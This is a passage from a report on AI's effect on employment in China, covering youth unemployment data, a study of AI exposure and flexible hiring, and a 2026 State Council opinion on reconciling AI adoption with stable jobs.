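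National figures show no collapse in employment. Premier Li Qiang's government work report (2026) gave an average urban unemployment rate of 5.2% for 2025 and 12.67 million new urban jobs. The rate was still around 5% in August 2026, according to Chan and Fu, but roughly three times as high for people aged 16 to 24 who were not students. One would expect this gap if firms stopped hiring beginners before they dismissed experienced staff. A weak economy would have a similar effect, so the gap doesn't prove that AI is responsible.

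刘, 张 and 田 analysed Chinese online job advertisements from 2014 to 2024 in *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*. When a firm's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, the share of flexible staff in its demand for labour was 1.13 percentage points higher. Such firms advertised for fewer full-time employees with little education or experience and for more flexible workers with similar backgrounds. AI had simplified the tasks, so a cheaper temporary worker could do them with its help. The effect is modest, and much of the period predates ChatGPT, but Zhu was also looking for cheaper workers who could do the job with AI when he hired at "D level".

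China's ageing population might eventually reduce the harm from automation. Chan and Fu quote the scholar Xuenan Cao, who expects China to have fewer than two working-age adults for each retiree by 2050, so automation could make up for some of the missing workers. But Liu's timetable ends in 2036, too early for this to help much.

### The government's answer

The Chinese government wants both fast AI adoption and stable employment. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) called for AI in almost every industry, and Shen and colleagues report a target of over 90% adoption for smart devices, agents and other applications by 2030. The national employment plan for 2026 to 2030, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), treats avoiding large-scale unemployment as a minimum requirement.

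On 23 October 2026, the day after Liu's interview, the State Council's General Office released its first detailed attempt to reconcile the two, *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026). An "opinion" of this kind instructs ministries and local governments but leaves much of the detail to them. Its 18 measures include these:

- Officials should favour AI where workers are scarce or the job is dangerous, and control its scope and pace in labour-intensive industries.
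- Companies introducing AI on a large scale are encouraged to try an "unemployment buffer period", telling affected workers in advance and helping them move to other work.
- Where a project needs market-access approval and could cause large job losses, reviewers must assess the employment risk at the same time.
- The government will survey AI's effects on jobs, build an early-warning system and include AI in its plans for mass unemployment.

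The policy includes some of Liu's 2025 agenda, notably early warning and training. It includes neither his special insurance nor a duty on companies to report displaced jobs, and displaced workers get ordinary unemployment benefits if they qualify. It also includes something like Hu Xijin's buffer zones, but no extra tax on AI companies.

The opinion's strongest caution applies to labour-intensive industries, a term that suggests garment factories and delivery riders more than programmers, designers or translators. A call centre might qualify, but Zhu's 20-person company almost certainly would not, and the opinion would not have required him to give his designer notice. Its effect on office workers depends largely on whether local officials apply the risk assessments broadly and whether companies adopt the buffer period voluntarily.

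### Where Hu fits

Hu's 2016 claim about cognition resembles Du's remark about "the AI of today", and we can't tell from either what Hu or Du would say about a system that writes contracts. Hu's 2023 comment that large models had brought "a major change" doesn't show where he stands in the debate either, since Gong or Liu could have said the same. It would be wrong to treat Hu's silence about layoffs as optimism or to attribute Liu's forecast to him.

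Hu differs most clearly from Lee on what people have that machines lack. In 2016 Hu named language and reasoning, while in 2026 Lee named trust, physical skill and the ability to cope with unpredictable situations.
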